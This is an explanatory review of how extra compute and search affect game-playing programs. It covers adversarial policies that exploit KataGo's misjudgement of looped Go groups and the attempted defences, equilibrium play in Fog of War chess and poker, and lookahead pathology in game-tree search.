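The adversary is a very weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

By Elo's formula, a 95.7% win rate puts the adversary 539 points above KataGo with 4,096 visits. That would be a rating of more than 5,000, well above any human, but its games against people would put it thousands of points lower. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No set of ratings can predict all four results. The adversary's place on a rating list would depend on whether it had played mostly KataGo or mostly people.

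Stronger versions of KataGo are not always harder for the adversary to beat. By the end of its training, the first adversary won nearly every game against the newest network but only about 22% against an older, weaker one. Each version seems to have somewhat different weaknesses, and the adversary learns to exploit those of one version.

### What KataGo misjudges

The second adversary wins by exploiting how KataGo judges groups of stones that form a closed ring. It gets KataGo to form a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring with a move most amateurs would find, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the whole ring, which decides the game.

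For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more gradually, although it is by far the weaker player.

A group in Go survives if it encloses at least two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, that the opponent can't fill. In the interview, Wu explains that in ordinary groups, players can often tell whether an eye is real by looking at the points around it. This shortcut fails for some looped groups, because stones that look disconnected near the eye may be connected around the loop. People can also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand after an explanation. KataGo's network seems to need many examples, and looped groups are rare in self-play.

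This fits the explanation for the scaling laws in Connect Four and other games that trained players are most accurate in common positions. KataGo played almost 57 million training games but got little practice with looped groups. More of the same training can greatly improve its results against ordinary opponents without correcting the error.

### More search helps, but slowly

A deep enough search would reveal that KataGo was about to lose the group. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and selected the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo found a correct move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

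Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against less search. The later version's captures took longer to complete. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with one million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

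Between 4,096 and ten million visits, the adversary's lead over standard KataGo fell from 623 Elo to 164, so KataGo gained about 135 Elo per tenfold increase in search. In the table of ordinary games, it gained 491 or more. The match at ten million visits had only 50 games, so the true gain against the adversary could be anywhere from about 100 to 170 Elo per tenfold increase. KataGo also used 1,024 parallel search threads in that match, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.

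At 135 Elo per tenfold increase in visits, KataGo would need around 160 million visits per move to win even half its games against this opponent. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Searching more is therefore a very inefficient way to use extra compute against this opponent.

The adversary doesn't gain much from extra search either. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more than 600 may have made it play worse. Its advantage comes from what it learned about KataGo in training.

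### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began adding positions with looped groups to KataGo's training. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from these positions, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits.

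Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, the adversary and KataGo repeatedly took turns training against each other. The other replaced KataGo's usual network with a transformer, the type behind most language models.

The table shows the results against newly trained adversaries and the earlier matches. Training compute includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

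| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, retrained | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, retrained | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
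| May 2024, retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues calculate that the adversary that beat the 2022 version used 10% as much compute as KataGo, while the earlier paper gives 14%. The figures differ because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute that went into KataGo.

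#### Retraining on difficult positions

More retraining did not steadily make KataGo safer. The May 2024 version had trained on difficult positions for longer than the December 2023 version, but the best adversary against it won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% against the older version. A better adversary might exist for either version, so each figure is a lower limit on how often an opponent could win. The 27% may therefore mean that the December version was harder to beat, or that the researchers found a weaker adversary for it.

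The 91% result came from a different weakness, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones that it could easily keep, apparently predicting that it can capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture. Replying to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of this work, KataGo's developer explained that this rule almost never affects which move is best. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same, so it had apparently not learned that the rule mattered there.

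The mistake in the gift attack becomes visible within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of looped groups. The gift adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is enough search for KataGo to beat the best human players. With more search, the gift adversary's win rate fell faster than those of the adversaries that exploit loops.

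#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues started the repeated contest with the 2022 version of KataGo and the adversary that beat it. They trained KataGo until it could beat this adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

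With 256 visits per move, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating earlier adversaries. But the adversary usually recovered when it trained next, so the side that had trained more recently tended to win. The final adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

The researchers also trained an adversary that hadn't taken part in the nine earlier rounds, using 5% as much compute as KataGo's total training. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo much harder to beat for an adversary trained with so little compute, as long as KataGo searched enough.

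This defence made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original 2022 version won 66% of games against the final defended version when both used 4,096 visits, a loss of about 115 Elo. Which version to use depends on whether the expected opponent is an ordinary strong player or one trained to exploit KataGo.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo's usual networks process the board through many layers, each combining information mainly from neighbouring points, so they might struggle to follow a group all the way around a loop. Transformers can compare distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits.

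An adversary trained against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing looped groups. Even the original adversary, which had not trained against this network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so the usual type of network is not the sole cause of the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that trains only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

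The transformer result is weaker evidence that opponents trained with little compute can win. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer. Most of that went into the earlier training against KataGo, and the additional training took about 70% as much compute as training the transformer.

### How much the attacker's advantages matter

KataGo did not learn from its losses in any of these matches. A professional who lost a large group this way would probably avoid the same trap in the next game. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against an adversary that had stopped learning took little compute. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to beat them. A stronger side that could keep retraining between games might therefore stay ahead, especially if it also had more compute for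 retraining.

But it would first have to discover the weakness. Players had used KataGo for about three years before anyone publicly exploited the looped-group weakness. In a single-game contest, retraining after a loss is too late. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that update themselves while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, but they didn't test any.

The adversary's access to KataGo was a larger advantage. It played about a million training games against KataGo, and during its search it could check how KataGo's network would respond. A weaker player facing KataGo for the first time in a match would have neither advantage.

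Exploiting the weakness takes much less access to the program than finding it. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then on a public server, and later beat it after giving it nine handicap stones. Others used the method to beat Golaxy and FineArt, commercial programs whose networks are not public.

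The adversary itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those results are remarkable for a beginner-level player, but not good enough to make it a serious rival in a match. The reliable wins came from an adversary trained against its particular opponent or a human expert who understood the weakness.

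The effect of search is the best argument that extra compute still protects the stronger side. More search lowered the adversary's win rate in every comparison of search levels in the table of defences. At 65,536 visits, the December 2023 version won 73% of games against its adversary, although *Beyond the Board* still describes its defences as incomplete.

Tseng and colleagues compared this improvement with how much KataGo gains from extra search against a copy of itself. Every defended version gained much less than that against their strongest adversaries. The May 2024 version gained about 149 Elo from sixteen times the search, or 124 Elo for each tenfold increase. The gain for each tenfold increase was 99 Elo for the version that went through nine rounds and 233 Elo for the December 2023 version.

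### Does skilled play become more transitive?

Wang and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 paper by Czarnecki and colleagues, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. By Wang's account, Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. Beginners can beat each other in circles because each has different bad habits, but strong players have fewer weaknesses to exploit. If so, ratings should predict results between the best programs better than results between beginners.

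The matches against KataGo don't directly refute this, because the adversary is not a skilled player by any ordinary standard. Among KataGo networks trained in the usual way, strength rises with search in much the same way, as expected if their games were mostly transitive. But the argument can't guarantee that a highly skilled player will beat every less skilled one, since KataGo was one of the most skilled Go players in the world and the adversary that beat it was a beginner.

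The nine rounds also produced a cycle that includes two strong players. The original KataGo beat the final defended version in 66% of games, the defended version nearly always beat the original adversary, and that adversary won 97% of its games against the original KataGo. Adding up the rating gaps would give the adversary about a 98% chance of beating the defended version, but it almost never did.

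The defended version of KataGo would rank below the original on a rating list of just those two, but it would still be the better choice against an opponent that might know the original's weakness. General strength and resistance to targeted attacks both matter in a contest of compute, because a rival with fewer resources has good reason to look for a weakness instead of trying to match its opponent's general strength.

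### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) tested a network that alternates between KataGo's usual type of layer and transformer layers. In 24 games from the original attack on KataGo, the estimated probability that the attack would succeed fell from 70% with an ordinary network to 24% with the mixed one. The mixed network was also stronger in normal play, so this defence avoided the loss of strength that came with the nine rounds.

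The mixed network judges those particular looped groups better, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it, so their result doesn't show how hard it would be to exploit. Retrained versions of KataGo also did well against old attacks and then lost to new ones.

KataGo's retraining has made the weakness harder for people to exploit. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with games from the research, includes one in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version by hand. KataGo used only one visit per move in that game, compared with 100,000 when he beat the 2022 version. The method is difficult for people to learn and requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

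In his interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the problem unsolved. Looped groups vary in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they interact with other groups. There are far too many combinations to include them all in training, so an unusual one could still cause the network to fail.

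By August 2026 the KataGo project had also released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they play much more strongly at the same number of visits and make fewer errors in complicated fights. The announcement doesn't mention looped groups, and nobody appears to have published results from training an adversary against these networks.

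## Fog of War chess and poker: extra compute under hidden information

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the opponent's king. In poker, players hold cards that their opponents can't see. Extra compute improves play in these games too, but even the best programs sometimes lose to much weaker opponents, and some of those losses result from decisions that were good given what the program could see.

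### Why good play has to be random

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a very small game to show what hidden information changes. Two players each secretly pick heads or tails. The first player gets 1 point if both pick heads, 2 points if both pick tails, and nothing if they differ. The second player loses whatever the first gains. A first player who always picks tails, hoping for 2 points, gets nothing once the opponent notices and switches to heads, and always picking heads fails in the same way.

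Suppose instead that the first player picks heads at random two-thirds of the time. If the opponent picks heads, the first player gets 1 point with probability 2/3. If the opponent picks tails, the first player gets 2 points with probability 1/3. The average is 2/3 of a point either way. The second player can hold the average down to 2/3 by also picking heads two-thirds of the time, so 2/3 is the value of the game. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

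If a game has no hidden information and is a draw under best play, a perfect player never loses it. In the coin game, however, perfect play guarantees only an average payoff. When both players follow the equilibrium, the first player gets nothing in four rounds out of nine.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example from Fog of War chess in which only the two kings are left. Black's king is in the corner on a8, White's is on c6, and it is White's turn. White moves at random to b6 or c7. Black's only safe move is to b8 in the first case and a7 in the second, but Black can't see where White moved. Black guesses wrong half the time and loses the king. White keeps some winning chances even after a correct guess, so White's expected score is above 75%. The same position is a draw in ordinary chess.

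Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, very occasionally loses in two moves as Black. White advances the c-pawn and Black replies by advancing the d-pawn two squares. White can then attack either that pawn or, with a queen move that Black can't see, the king. Black has no move that defends both. If Black always protected the king, White could always take the pawn, so Obscuro sometimes leaves the king undefended, and a beginner who happened to make the right two moves could beat it. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these quick losses are part of optimal play.

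### How Obscuro searches

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. The list averages about 17,000 positions and can reach a million. That is too many to analyse one by one, so the program randomly samples a few hundred and adds them to the tree of moves left over from its previous turn.

The tree also has to include positions that Obscuro has ruled out but the opponent may still think possible, because the opponent's best move depends on them. The opponent, in turn, has to consider which positions Obscuro might not have ruled out. Including every layer of this reasoning could add more than 10^18 positions, so Obscuro ignores the more remote layers.

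Two calculations then run in parallel. One searches for an approximate equilibrium of the current tree by repeatedly shifting each player's probabilities towards moves that would have done better. The other adds new positions, mostly where the current strategies are likely to lead, and scores them with Stockfish 14's evaluation function as if every piece were visible. When time runs out, Obscuro picks at random from at most three of its most probable moves. With five seconds per move, the tree averages about a million positions and reaches 11 plies. More time gives Obscuro a larger tree and a more accurate equilibrium of that tree.

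Obscuro, running on an ordinary six-core desktop computer, beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4. It also won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and lost the other three.

### What doubling the time buys

Zhang and Sandholm matched copies of Obscuro against each other in 10,000-game matches, giving one copy twice as much time per move. The table shows the results for the copy with more time, with each score converted to Elo.

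| Seconds per move | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 5,162 | 943 | 3,895 | 44 |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 5,031 | 1,231 | 3,738 | 45 |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 4,923 | 1,503 | 3,574 | 47 |
| 1 against 1/2 | 4,617 | 1,566 | 3,817 | 28 |
| 2 against 1 | 4,589 | 1,561 | 3,850 | 26 |
| 4 against 2 | 4,463 | 1,530 | 4,007 | 16 |
| 8 against 4 | 4,501 | 1,482 | 4,017 | 17 |
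| 16 against 8 | 4,448 | 1,563 | 3,989 | 16 |

The side with twice the time scored just over 56% at the shortest setting and 52.3% at the longest. Each Elo figure has a 95% margin of about ±6 points, so the gain is clearly smaller in the last three matches than in the first three, but the last three don't differ measurably from one another. Over those last three, the compute exponent k is about 0.13.

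In ordinary chess, the gain from doubling Stockfish 8's budget fell from 335 Elo to 14 as the budget grew. Obscuro's gains start much lower and end at about the same level. At the largest budgets, however, Stockfish lost only 5 games in 1,000 when it had eight times as much time as its copy. Obscuro's last three gains, added together, suggest that it would score 57% with the same advantage. If the draw rate stayed the same, it would still lose about 35% of its games.

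Fog of War chess has fewer draws than ordinary chess, partly because a player who leaves the opponent without a legal move wins, and the game goes on even when only the kings are left. The share of draws rose from 9% in the shortest match to 15% in the third and then stayed there, while the gain per doubling of time fell by two-thirds. Draws therefore can't explain why extra time became less valuable here, although they partly explain it in ordinary chess.

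One possible reason is that Obscuro is approaching equilibrium. Another is that it has weaknesses that extra time doesn't remove, such as scoring positions as if nothing were hidden. Fog of War chess is too large for anyone to calculate the program's exploitability exactly, so we can't tell from the matches which explanation is right.

The results show that Obscuro needs much more thinking time to become substantially stronger. The gains from eight doublings add up to 239 Elo, which implies a score of about 80% against a version with 1/256 of the time. The actual score may be lower, because randomised play can make the gap between two players smaller than their results against a third player of intermediate strength would suggest, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

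Obscuro gained 262 Elo from using Stockfish's evaluation function instead of a crude one that counts only material and visible squares. Limiting its choice to a few reliable moves added 148 Elo compared with a version that randomised more freely, because rarely chosen moves in an unfinished calculation are often errors. When Obscuro played itself at five seconds per move, White scored 57.5%, a lead of 52 Elo. Based on the gains measured at longer time settings, Black would need about nine times White's thinking time to make up for moving second.

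### One game, a hundred games and a thousand

In the last match in the table, the side with 16 seconds per move won 44% of the games and lost 40%. Twice the compute is therefore a poor predictor of who will win a particular game, but the results show how long a match must be for the extra compute to become decisive.

The average score per game is

0.4448 + 0.1563/2 = 0.523

The variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score:

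0.4448 × 1² + 0.1563 × (1/2)² − 0.523² = 0.210

The standard deviation, a measure of how much luck affects one game, is the square root of this, or 0.459. Over n games, the stronger side can expect to finish 0.023n points above half. Luck typically moves its total by 0.459√n points. The expected lead grows faster than the luck, and the ratio between them is

z = 0.023n / (0.459√n) = 0.05√n

For 100 games, z is 0.5. A bell curve has 69% of its area above the point half a standard deviation below its centre, so the stronger side has about a 69% chance of the higher total. That 69% includes half of the roughly 4% of matches that would end tied. For 1,000 games, z is 1.58 and the chance is 94%. Reaching 99% would take about 2,200 games.

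The calculation assumes that the result of one game doesn't affect the next. This is reasonable for two copies of Obscuro, which doesn't model its opponent, but people learn from earlier games. The top-ranked player had a night to study the first ten games of the match before playing the other ten. If one side adapts and the other doesn't, a long match may stop favouring the side with more compute.

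### Equilibrium play in poker

In heads-up Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five face-up cards, and bet over four rounds. The limit version fixes the size of every bet and has about 3 × 10^14 situations in which a player must decide what to do. In 2015, it became the first hidden-information game played competitively by people that researchers had nearly solved (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*).

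They used a form of counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which a program plays both sides, starting with random actions. At each decision, the program calculates how much better or worse every other action would have done and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, repeating this brings the two strategies close to an equilibrium. The hold'em calculation went through the whole game 1,579 times and took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

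The resulting strategy, called Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. To judge whether this was small enough, the researchers imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck gives the result of each hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average result per hand over that lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. Even the best possible opponent would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing that lifetime behind.

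More compute can't beat an exact equilibrium strategy. An opponent with unlimited compute could find the best reply, but by definition that reply earns only the game value. In limit hold'em, this value is an advantage for the dealer of 88 to 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the players take turns dealing, the advantage evens out and the equilibrium player loses nothing on average. This holds even if the opponent reads the entire strategy in advance, as long as the cards and random choices stay secret.

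The equilibrium strategy doesn't win as much as possible from weak players. In the coin game, it averages 2/3 of a point per round against an opponent who always picks tails. Always picking tails in reply would earn 2 points per round, but the opponent could switch to heads at any moment. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) say that any attempt to exploit an opponent creates this kind of risk, apart from certain restricted methods. They add that, except in small games, programs needed too many hands to learn an opponent's habits as well as people can.

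In poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play profits from many of an opponent's mistakes, but it may do so slowly. Many earlier poker programs were highly exploitable, yet they all lost to Cepheus at lower rates than the best fifth of its regular human opponents. The leading programs also differed widely in exploitability but had beaten each other by tiny margins. As with KataGo in Go, results against ordinary opponents were a poor guide to how a program would do against an opponent designed to beat it.

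### What search during play added

No-limit hold'em lets players choose how much to bet, which raises the number of decision points to about 10^161, too many for any computer to go through even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, a program for the two-player version. Libratus first computed a strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified game in which it treated similar hands as the same and considered only some bet sizes. From the third betting round on, it worked out a more detailed strategy while playing.

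Solving part of a poker hand separately can make a program easier to exploit. If the program assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, the opponent can take advantage by playing differently. In one small test game, this method made the program nearly ten times as exploitable as it was without search.

Libratus avoided most of this risk by solving a slightly altered game, in which the opponent can either play on or take the amount their hand would be worth against the blueprint. Libratus then searches for a strategy that makes playing on no more profitable than taking the money, whatever hand the opponent holds. If its estimates of those amounts are accurate, the more detailed strategy gives the opponent no advantage they didn't already have against the blueprint.

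Without search, Libratus played only its precomputed strategy and lost to the previous best program by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With search, it won by 63 ± 28. That program had beaten the next two programs by only 12 and 24. Libratus then beat four top professionals by 147 over 120,000 hands, played across 20 days in 2017. If the hands were independent, a lead that large would arise by luck in about one of 5,000 such matches.

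Libratus could search only late in a hand, because it always calculated to the end. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced a way to stop searching before the end. A chess program can stop at a position and estimate its value, but in poker that value depends on how the searching player has played to get there. For example, if a player makes a bet only with the best hands, that bet is worth little because opponents learn to fold.

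Pluribus, a six-player poker program, used this method after the first betting round. Wherever its search stopped, each player could finish the hand in one of four ways, using either the blueprint or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. If the search tested an unbalanced strategy, the simulated opponents could switch to the version that did best against it. Search also let Pluribus respond to the exact size of a bet and treat each hand separately in the current round. Preparing the blueprint would have cost about $144 at 2019 prices, and Pluribus played on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus.

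Faster hardware still helps, because such programs have only seconds to search. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) ran the calculation in parallel on a desktop machine and made it about 3.3 times as fast, at around 50 milliseconds per pass. At that speed, a program could complete about 200 passes in ten seconds instead of 60.

### Three or more players

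Every finite game has an equilibrium, but with three or more players, following one no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each calculate a different one and take their place in it, two of them may end up side by side. Extra compute helps a player find an equilibrium, but it doesn't reveal which one the others have chosen.

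This problem doesn't arise with two players, because any equilibrium strategy for one side works with any equilibrium strategy for the other. With a third player, two opponents can also cooperate, or one player's mistakes can benefit another. Calculating an equilibrium becomes much harder, and regret minimization may never reach one.

Pluribus won even though it had none of the two-player guarantees. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it gained an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25, after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who had won six World Series of Poker events according to Carnegie Mellon University, lost an average of 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The standard error was 20, so his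 loss is too close to zero to rule out luck.

### Stratego and Battleship

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent which is which. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth as much as an earlier project that failed to reach the level of the best humans. Ataraxos also searched for an average of 1.26 seconds before each move, and deeper searches made it stronger in tests.

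Kubicek and colleagues asked whether extra compute helps a program more when spent on the current situation or on general training. They gave two players the same additional time at each decision. One used it to improve its strategy for its current situation, while the other continued training from the start of the game. In Battleship, where players search for each other's hidden ships, the player that focused on its current situation won more than 80% of the time.

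The benefit depended on how good the starting strategy was. In small games where Kubicek and colleagues could measure exploitability, extra calculation greatly improved weak strategies. But in two card games, the method designed to be safe made the strongest strategies slightly more exploitable. Its safety guarantee applies only once the calculation has converged, and the researchers suspect that the calculation had too little time and relied on noisy estimates.

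## Games in which more search or a larger network makes play worse

In most of the experiments so far, extra compute improved play or made little difference. In some games, however, a program that looks further ahead chooses worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. Dana Nau described it in his 1979 doctoral thesis at Duke University, and Don Beal discovered it independently at about the same time. Similarly, neural networks trained to play Oware and checkers play better as they get larger, but beyond a certain size they play worse.

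### How a deeper search can add mistakes

A program that can't search to the end of a game has to judge the positions where it stops. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) use a small example in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* to show how errors in those judgements can grow. In the example, each player chooses between two moves per turn, and the program judges every position as won or lost and gets one in ten wrong at random.

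White is to move and has two options, only one of which wins. Both of Black's replies to the good move leave White winning, but one of Black's replies to the bad move wins for Black. If the program judges the two positions right after White's moves, it has a 10% chance of misjudging each.

If the program searches one turn further, it evaluates Black's replies instead and assumes that Black will pick the better one. It now mistakes the good move for a loss if it evaluates either reply wrongly, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. It mistakes the bad move for a win only if it evaluates Black's winning reply wrongly and the other one correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

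When the program gives both moves the same rating, it picks one at random. Its chance of choosing the good move is therefore 100% minus the average of the two error rates, so the extra turn of search lowers it from 90% to 86%. The program also misjudges White's original position more often, 17.3% of the time compared with 10% without search. This is because it evaluates the position as lost for White when it misjudges the good move and correctly rejects the bad one, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.91.

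If the whole game follows this pattern, a winning player always has exactly one winning move. Repeating the calculation then gives an 83% chance of choosing correctly with three turns of search, 77% with four and 64% with seven. As long as the error rates are small, they roughly double every two turns. With ten moves per turn and only one winning move, they would grow almost tenfold every two turns. Deeper search helps in such a game only if the program's judgements improve faster than this as the game nears its end.

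### A game of halving the board

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found that more search made play worse in a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search. The game starts with a random 1 or 0 on every square of a board. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins; otherwise, the opponent wins. A simple way to judge a position is to count the 1s.

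Nau calculated how often a program that counts 1s would choose correctly between a winning move and a losing one. He then simulated a second game with the same rules but a different starting board. Each possible move has a value of +1 or −1, chosen at random, and a final square contains a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions one move apart therefore tend to be similar in strength. The table gives the program's chance of choosing correctly with ten moves left.

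| Turns searched | Pearl's game | Version with similar neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 95.4% |
| 7 | 65.6% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.4% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, most of the decline comes just before the search is deep enough to give exact answers. With 15 moves left, the chance falls from 58.8% when the program searches one turn ahead to 50.1% when it searches thirteen, so a program that has compared thousands of boards does little better than a coin toss.

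The count of 1s becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. A one-turn search using the count finds the winning move 90% of the time when four moves are left, compared with 67.5% when ten are left. Deeper searches therefore choose worse moves despite using more accurate counts.

### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau suggested that chess resembles his second game. A strong chess position usually leads to other strong positions, and a player who is far ahead often has several winning moves. In the worked example, if both of White's moves won, the program would rate the position as lost for White only if it evaluated both moves wrongly, which has a probability of 1%.

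Pearl doubted that chess positions are similar enough for this to be the whole explanation, because a bad move can ruin almost any position. *Search versus Knowledge* (Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko) reports that he thought search works because games like chess are full of traps that end the game early. A search that reaches one of these endings gets an exact result instead of an estimate. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) argues that neither similar positions nor traps are necessary as long as errors become less likely at greater depth. Pearl's game shows that they must also become less likely fast enough.

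Sadikov and colleagues tested these ideas on the chess endgame of king and rook against king. They took a table of the exact number of moves to checkmate in each position, added random errors, and used the altered table to judge positions in searches up to 32 plies deep. This endgame has similar neighbouring positions and plenty of traps, since White can easily lose the rook. Even so, deeper search generally did not make the evaluations more accurate, and often made them less accurate.

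Sadikov and colleagues played out 25,233 positions against a perfect defender. White still won faster with deeper search, until the gains levelled off, as long as the typical error in the table was below three moves. White picks the move that seems to lead to the quickest mate, and the lowest of several inaccurate estimates is usually too low. This makes most positions look better for White by a similar amount, so it hardly affects which move looks best. A program can therefore choose better moves even as its evaluations get worse.

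Deeper search can also make play worse in chess. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, a 2010 study by Nau and others found lookahead pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess endgame positions it examined, although deeper search helped overall. The study also found that pathology is more likely when players have many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and when the evaluation has so few possible scores that many positions get the same one.

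The study also found pathology throughout kalah, a game of seeds and pits like Oware, when there were enough possible moves per turn. But the researchers had simplified the rules. They ended games after a fixed number of moves, let players pass by choosing an empty pit, and removed the extra turns players can normally earn.

A program can limit the harm from deeper search by tracking how reliable each evaluation is. Zuckerman and colleagues wrote one that ignores the result of a deeper search if evaluating the position directly is less likely to be wrong. In the worked example, this cuts the error for White's original position from 17.3% to 9.1%. In simplified kalah, their program won more games than an ordinary one at every search depth they tried, with 10,000 games at each depth. However, it must examine positions that alpha-beta search can skip, so an ordinary program could search deeper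 in the same time.

Nau's 1983 follow-up, *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited*, tested a different remedy, in which the program treats its evaluations as probabilities of winning. The method avoided the problem in games where deeper search made play worse, and in other games it chose correctly almost exactly as often as ordinary search.

### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked for the effect in the type of search that most modern Go programs use. They generated artificial games in which a player in a winning position always has at least one winning move, and each other move has a fixed probability of being a losing move, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, the player has exactly one winning move, as in the worked example.

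The experiments used 500 generated games for each combination of settings, and the program examined between 10 and 100,000 positions before choosing a move. Scores were drawn at random from those that Stockfish 13 gave to winning and losing chess positions, to imitate a realistic evaluation.

At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per turn and the search explored widely instead of concentrating on promising moves. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search also got worse with depth in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 or more, even though the evaluation had many possible scores.

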